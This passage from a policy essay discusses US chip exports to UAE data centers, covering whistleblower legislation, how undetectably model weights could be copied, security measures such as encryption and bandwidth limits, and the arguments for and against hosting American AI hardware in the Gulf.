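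Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers, which would help investigators find out about schemes that data from the chips doesn't reveal. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to Senator Warner's office (2026), but it still needed House approval at that point. Informants helped expose Khan's network when customs officers had found nothing, so relying on informants has a better record than searching containers.

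### Copied weights leave nothing missing

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The original would stay on the company's servers and work as before. The theft would not require a shipment through Jebel Ali, and checking every serial number on the campus would not reveal it.

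The rates and routes of diverted goods are of almost no use in predicting whether anyone would detect the theft of model weights. No public case appears to involve weights stolen from a data center in the UAE, but that is weak reassurance because a theft could leave little trace.

A few episodes in the record involved information, and they are a better guide: Khan's copied blueprints, the P-2 drawings his network gave Iran, and the software G42 allegedly gave Huawei. Intelligence work or people with inside knowledge exposed these episodes, in some cases years later, and cargo inspections exposed none of them.

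Three episodes, one of them only an allegation, are too few for a forecast, but they suggest that a theft of weights might stay hidden for years. Centrifuge drawings were still valuable after a decade, whereas an AI model may be outdated within a year or two. That limits how long a thief can benefit, but a theft discovered late would already have done most of its damage.

The law offers only limited protection against the theft of model weights. The United States removed its separate export control category for weights in November 2026, although a thief could still face charges under other American laws, such as those on trade secrets. Whether Emirati law covers weights would depend on the wording of the country's control list. A clear ban might make companies more careful and would give prosecutors a charge to bring, but they could bring it only if someone noticed the copying.

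The risk of theft depends largely on who can reach the weights. Cloud engineers need access to keep the systems running, and technicians handle the machines. A company can encrypt the stored weights, keep the keys outside the UAE, require two people to approve sensitive actions and limit how much data can leave the building. At a limit of 100 megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 22 hours, giving security staff a better chance to notice.

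These measures are less effective against the state that controls the territory. Chips need the unencrypted weights to run a model, so encrypting the stored file is not enough. Some newer chips can shield data from the people operating the server, but a government could seize the machine and give its engineers months to attack it. It could also pressure foreign employees, whose right to live in the country depends on their visas. During the war with Iran, the UAE reportedly canceled some residents' visas without warning.

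The UAE has also paid for hacking operations, as in the Project Raven case. None of this is evidence that it has taken weights or plans to. An American data center could also have a dishonest engineer, so the extra risk of hosting in the UAE comes mainly from a foreign government's power over the site and its staff. A company can avoid that risk by running only models whose theft it could tolerate in the UAE and keeping its most capable ones in its home country.

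### The case for and against hosting

Patel and colleagues (2025) support the Gulf deals in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, writing that the deals raise "real concerns – but none that the US can't address." According to ChinaTalk's summary, they argue that the Gulf offers money and electrical power and would become tied to American technology. Their support depends on safeguards that go well beyond counting server racks. They call for tight security, including for model weights, and consider physical inspections essential.

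Sacks adds that refusing to sell would "push them into the arms of China." In March 2026 he still rejected the claim that selling a chip to the UAE was like selling it to China (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). That claim is too strong. The better objection is that a small share of a very large number of chips could leak, or that Chinese customers could rent them.

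The ChinaTalk post opposes the deals as their defenders have explained them, but not every possible deal. It doesn't regard the UAE as a reliable ally, and would want Americans to control and monitor the data centers, physically and digitally, at least as closely as they do at home. The United States would then not have to trust the UAE's intentions, although the Emirati government could still cut the power or send in troops.

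The two sides also disagree about what would happen to the chips if they didn't go to the UAE. The ChinaTalk article argues that the supply of advanced chips is essentially fixed and that American companies could afford to buy them all, so a chip in Abu Dhabi is one fewer in the United States. This argument is much weaker if American companies lack the electricity to run more chips at home, because hosting some abroad would then put to use chips that would otherwise sit idle. The article accepts that the UAE's power could be a real benefit but favors building more power plants in the United States.

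*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) criticizes the July 2026 rule because it is unclear what the United States received in return for relaxing its controls. Regular inventories, random inspections and American-run location checks would have been obvious requests, since the UAE wanted the chips and most of the campus was still unbuilt. The two governments may have agreed on some of these privately, but the published rule requires none of them.
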